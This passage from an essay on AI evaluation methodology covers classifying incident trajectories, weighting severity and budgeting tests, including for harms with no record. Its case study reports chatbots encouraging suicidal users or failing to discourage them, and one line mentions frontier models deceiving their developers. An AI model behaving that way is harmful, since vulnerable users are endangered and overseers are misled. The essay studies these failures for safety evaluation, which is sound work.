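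*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* sets out a method for separating these quantities. The analyst first writes a question that fixes who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. The next step is to estimate harm and exposure for two periods, using direct measurements if they exist, then combinations of partial sources, then expert judgement. If the experts' range is too wide, the analyst gives no answer. Otherwise, the two trends place the harm on one of four trajectories:

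| Trajectory | Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Investigate urgently, perhaps regulate |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising | Keep watching in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat | Continue the current approach |

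The invented chatbot is on the mitigating trajectory, and real chatbots in the paper's main case study probably are too. That case study covers conversations in which people in the United States seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The event to count is a conversation in which the AI system encourages these thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them.

No complete count exists, so the researchers combined user numbers, web traffic and figures from OpenAI. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers estimated from tests that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired responses about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

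| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

News databases give a very different impression. After removing duplicates and general stories from the OECD's incident monitor, the researchers were left with one individual case and one harm for 2024, and three cases and four harms for 2025. Someone relying on those counts might have concluded that chatbots had become four times as dangerous.

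The totals in the case study are rough, though. OpenAI's tests used challenging conversations, so applying the results to all relevant conversations probably overstates the number of bad responses in both years. The estimate also treats other companies' chatbots as if they were ChatGPT, whose share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the period. After allowing for uncertainty, the method gives a 59% probability that the trajectory is mitigating, 32% that the data are inconclusive, and 10% that the trajectory is escalating. The figures count bad responses, which are strictly hazards, so they don't measure how many people were harmed.

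Rates are hardest to estimate for malicious users. The same paper could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed ones go unreported. Kumar and colleagues similarly warn against calculating failure rates from their registry, which doesn't record how many times AI agents ran without trouble.

A harm's trajectory is only a starting point for deciding how much to test it. A harm that is lessening but still affects millions of conversations may deserve more tests than an escalating one that affects a few dozen.

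### Weighing severity

Multiplying exposure, failure rate and the severity of the likely harm gives a better measure of a combination's importance than frequency alone, because ranking by frequency alone would put most of the budget into common, minor failures. Severity is the hardest of the three factors to quantify.

The most developed public source is the MIT AI Incident Tracker. It classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* A language model reads the reports and rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* takes ten of these categories from CSET's framework and adds psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. An incident can count in several categories, and "negligible" includes incidents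 with no reported harm of that type.

The levels have an order but no fixed distance between them, so *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats the tracker's scores as ordinal ratings. Anyone who multiplies incident counts by severity has to choose a weight for each level, and the data don't determine those weights. The choice can change which cell an evaluator prioritizes. Suppose one cell has 100 incidents at level 2 and another has ten at level 5. If the level numbers serve as weights, the first cell scores 200 and the second 50. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below, with a weight of 1 for level 1, the first scores 1,000 and the second 100,000.

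One way to avoid hiding that choice is to keep the counts separate. *AI Harmonics* (2025) describes a table that lists, for each category of harm, how many incidents received each severity rating. An evaluator can use such a table to first test every category that has a catastrophic incident, without having to decide how many minor harms equal one death.

The ratings are also uncertain. When two of Jiao and colleagues' annotators judged whether an incident carried a plausible risk of a worse outcome, their agreement was only κ = 0.58. Severity can also depend on what people do with an output. In one of their cases, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The detector made an ordinary mistake, which became serious because no person had to confirm it before the police responded.

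The tracker also can't record harms that build up across many events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives the example of people losing work to AI, which no single incident report would capture. The version of the data in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* contains 567 incidents involving malicious actors and 24 involving socioeconomic and environmental harms. An evaluator who allocated tests in proportion to these counts would run about 24 times as many tests on the first group, partly because the database could not record much of the second.

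### Saving part of the budget for harms with no record

Past incidents may be a poor guide to the harms evaluators most want to prevent. There are no incident reports for catastrophes that have never happened or for failures of products that haven't been released. The mix of reports also changes quickly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline* shows that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation took a larger share of reported incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems for generating images, video or voices now account for around half. A plan based on the incidents of 2021 would have neglected both. News-based databases also over-represent striking stories, as Hoffmann warned about CSET's sample.

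Finding no incidents does not rule out a low incident rate. If a million independent conversations pass without an incident, the true rate could be as high as about three per million, at the 95% confidence level. For a chatbot with a billion conversations a year, that would mean up to about 3,000 incidents.

The objection is correct, but it applies only to using past incidents alone. Near misses and demonstrations can provide evidence before anyone gets hurt. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 285 records come from researchers who disclosed or demonstrated a weakness, and only five of those involved real harm, so counting harms alone would exclude the other 280. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to report certain cases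 in which a frontier model deceives them and raises catastrophic risk, even if no harm follows.

Evaluators can also find tests for new products by looking at the conditions behind old incidents. *RiskLens* (2026) recommends asking which circumstances made a failure possible, whether the new product shares them and what would prevent a similar outcome. Products that seem to have little in common can share these circumstances. For example, if an AI agent that pays invoices issues alerts that can freeze a supplier's account without anyone checking, it shares that condition with the school's weapons detector.

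None of this will reveal a completely new kind of failure, and Sidhu and colleagues list forecasting such failures as an open problem. The practical reply is to reserve some of the budget for them. Suppose an evaluator can afford 5,000 tests:

| Use | Tests | How to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Basic coverage | 720 | Ten for each of the 72 combinations |
| Known problems | 3,000 | Cells with the most estimated damage |
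| Severe harms with little or no record | 640 | Expert judgement, near misses and demonstrations |
| Open-ended search | 640 | Testers work without a list |

No research supports these exact shares, and an evaluator of a system with dangerous capabilities should reserve far more for severe harms. The shares should also change with the results. If the open-ended search keeps finding serious failures, evaluators should give it more of the next budget. The diffuse harms that the tracker misses need separate funding, because to measure them evaluators would have to follow users for months instead of running more tests.

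When testers find a new failure, it sometimes fits an existing cell that needed more tests. In other cases, as with the software around the Kimi models, the failure depends on something that none of the labels record, so the evaluator has to add an axis and label the old tests along it.
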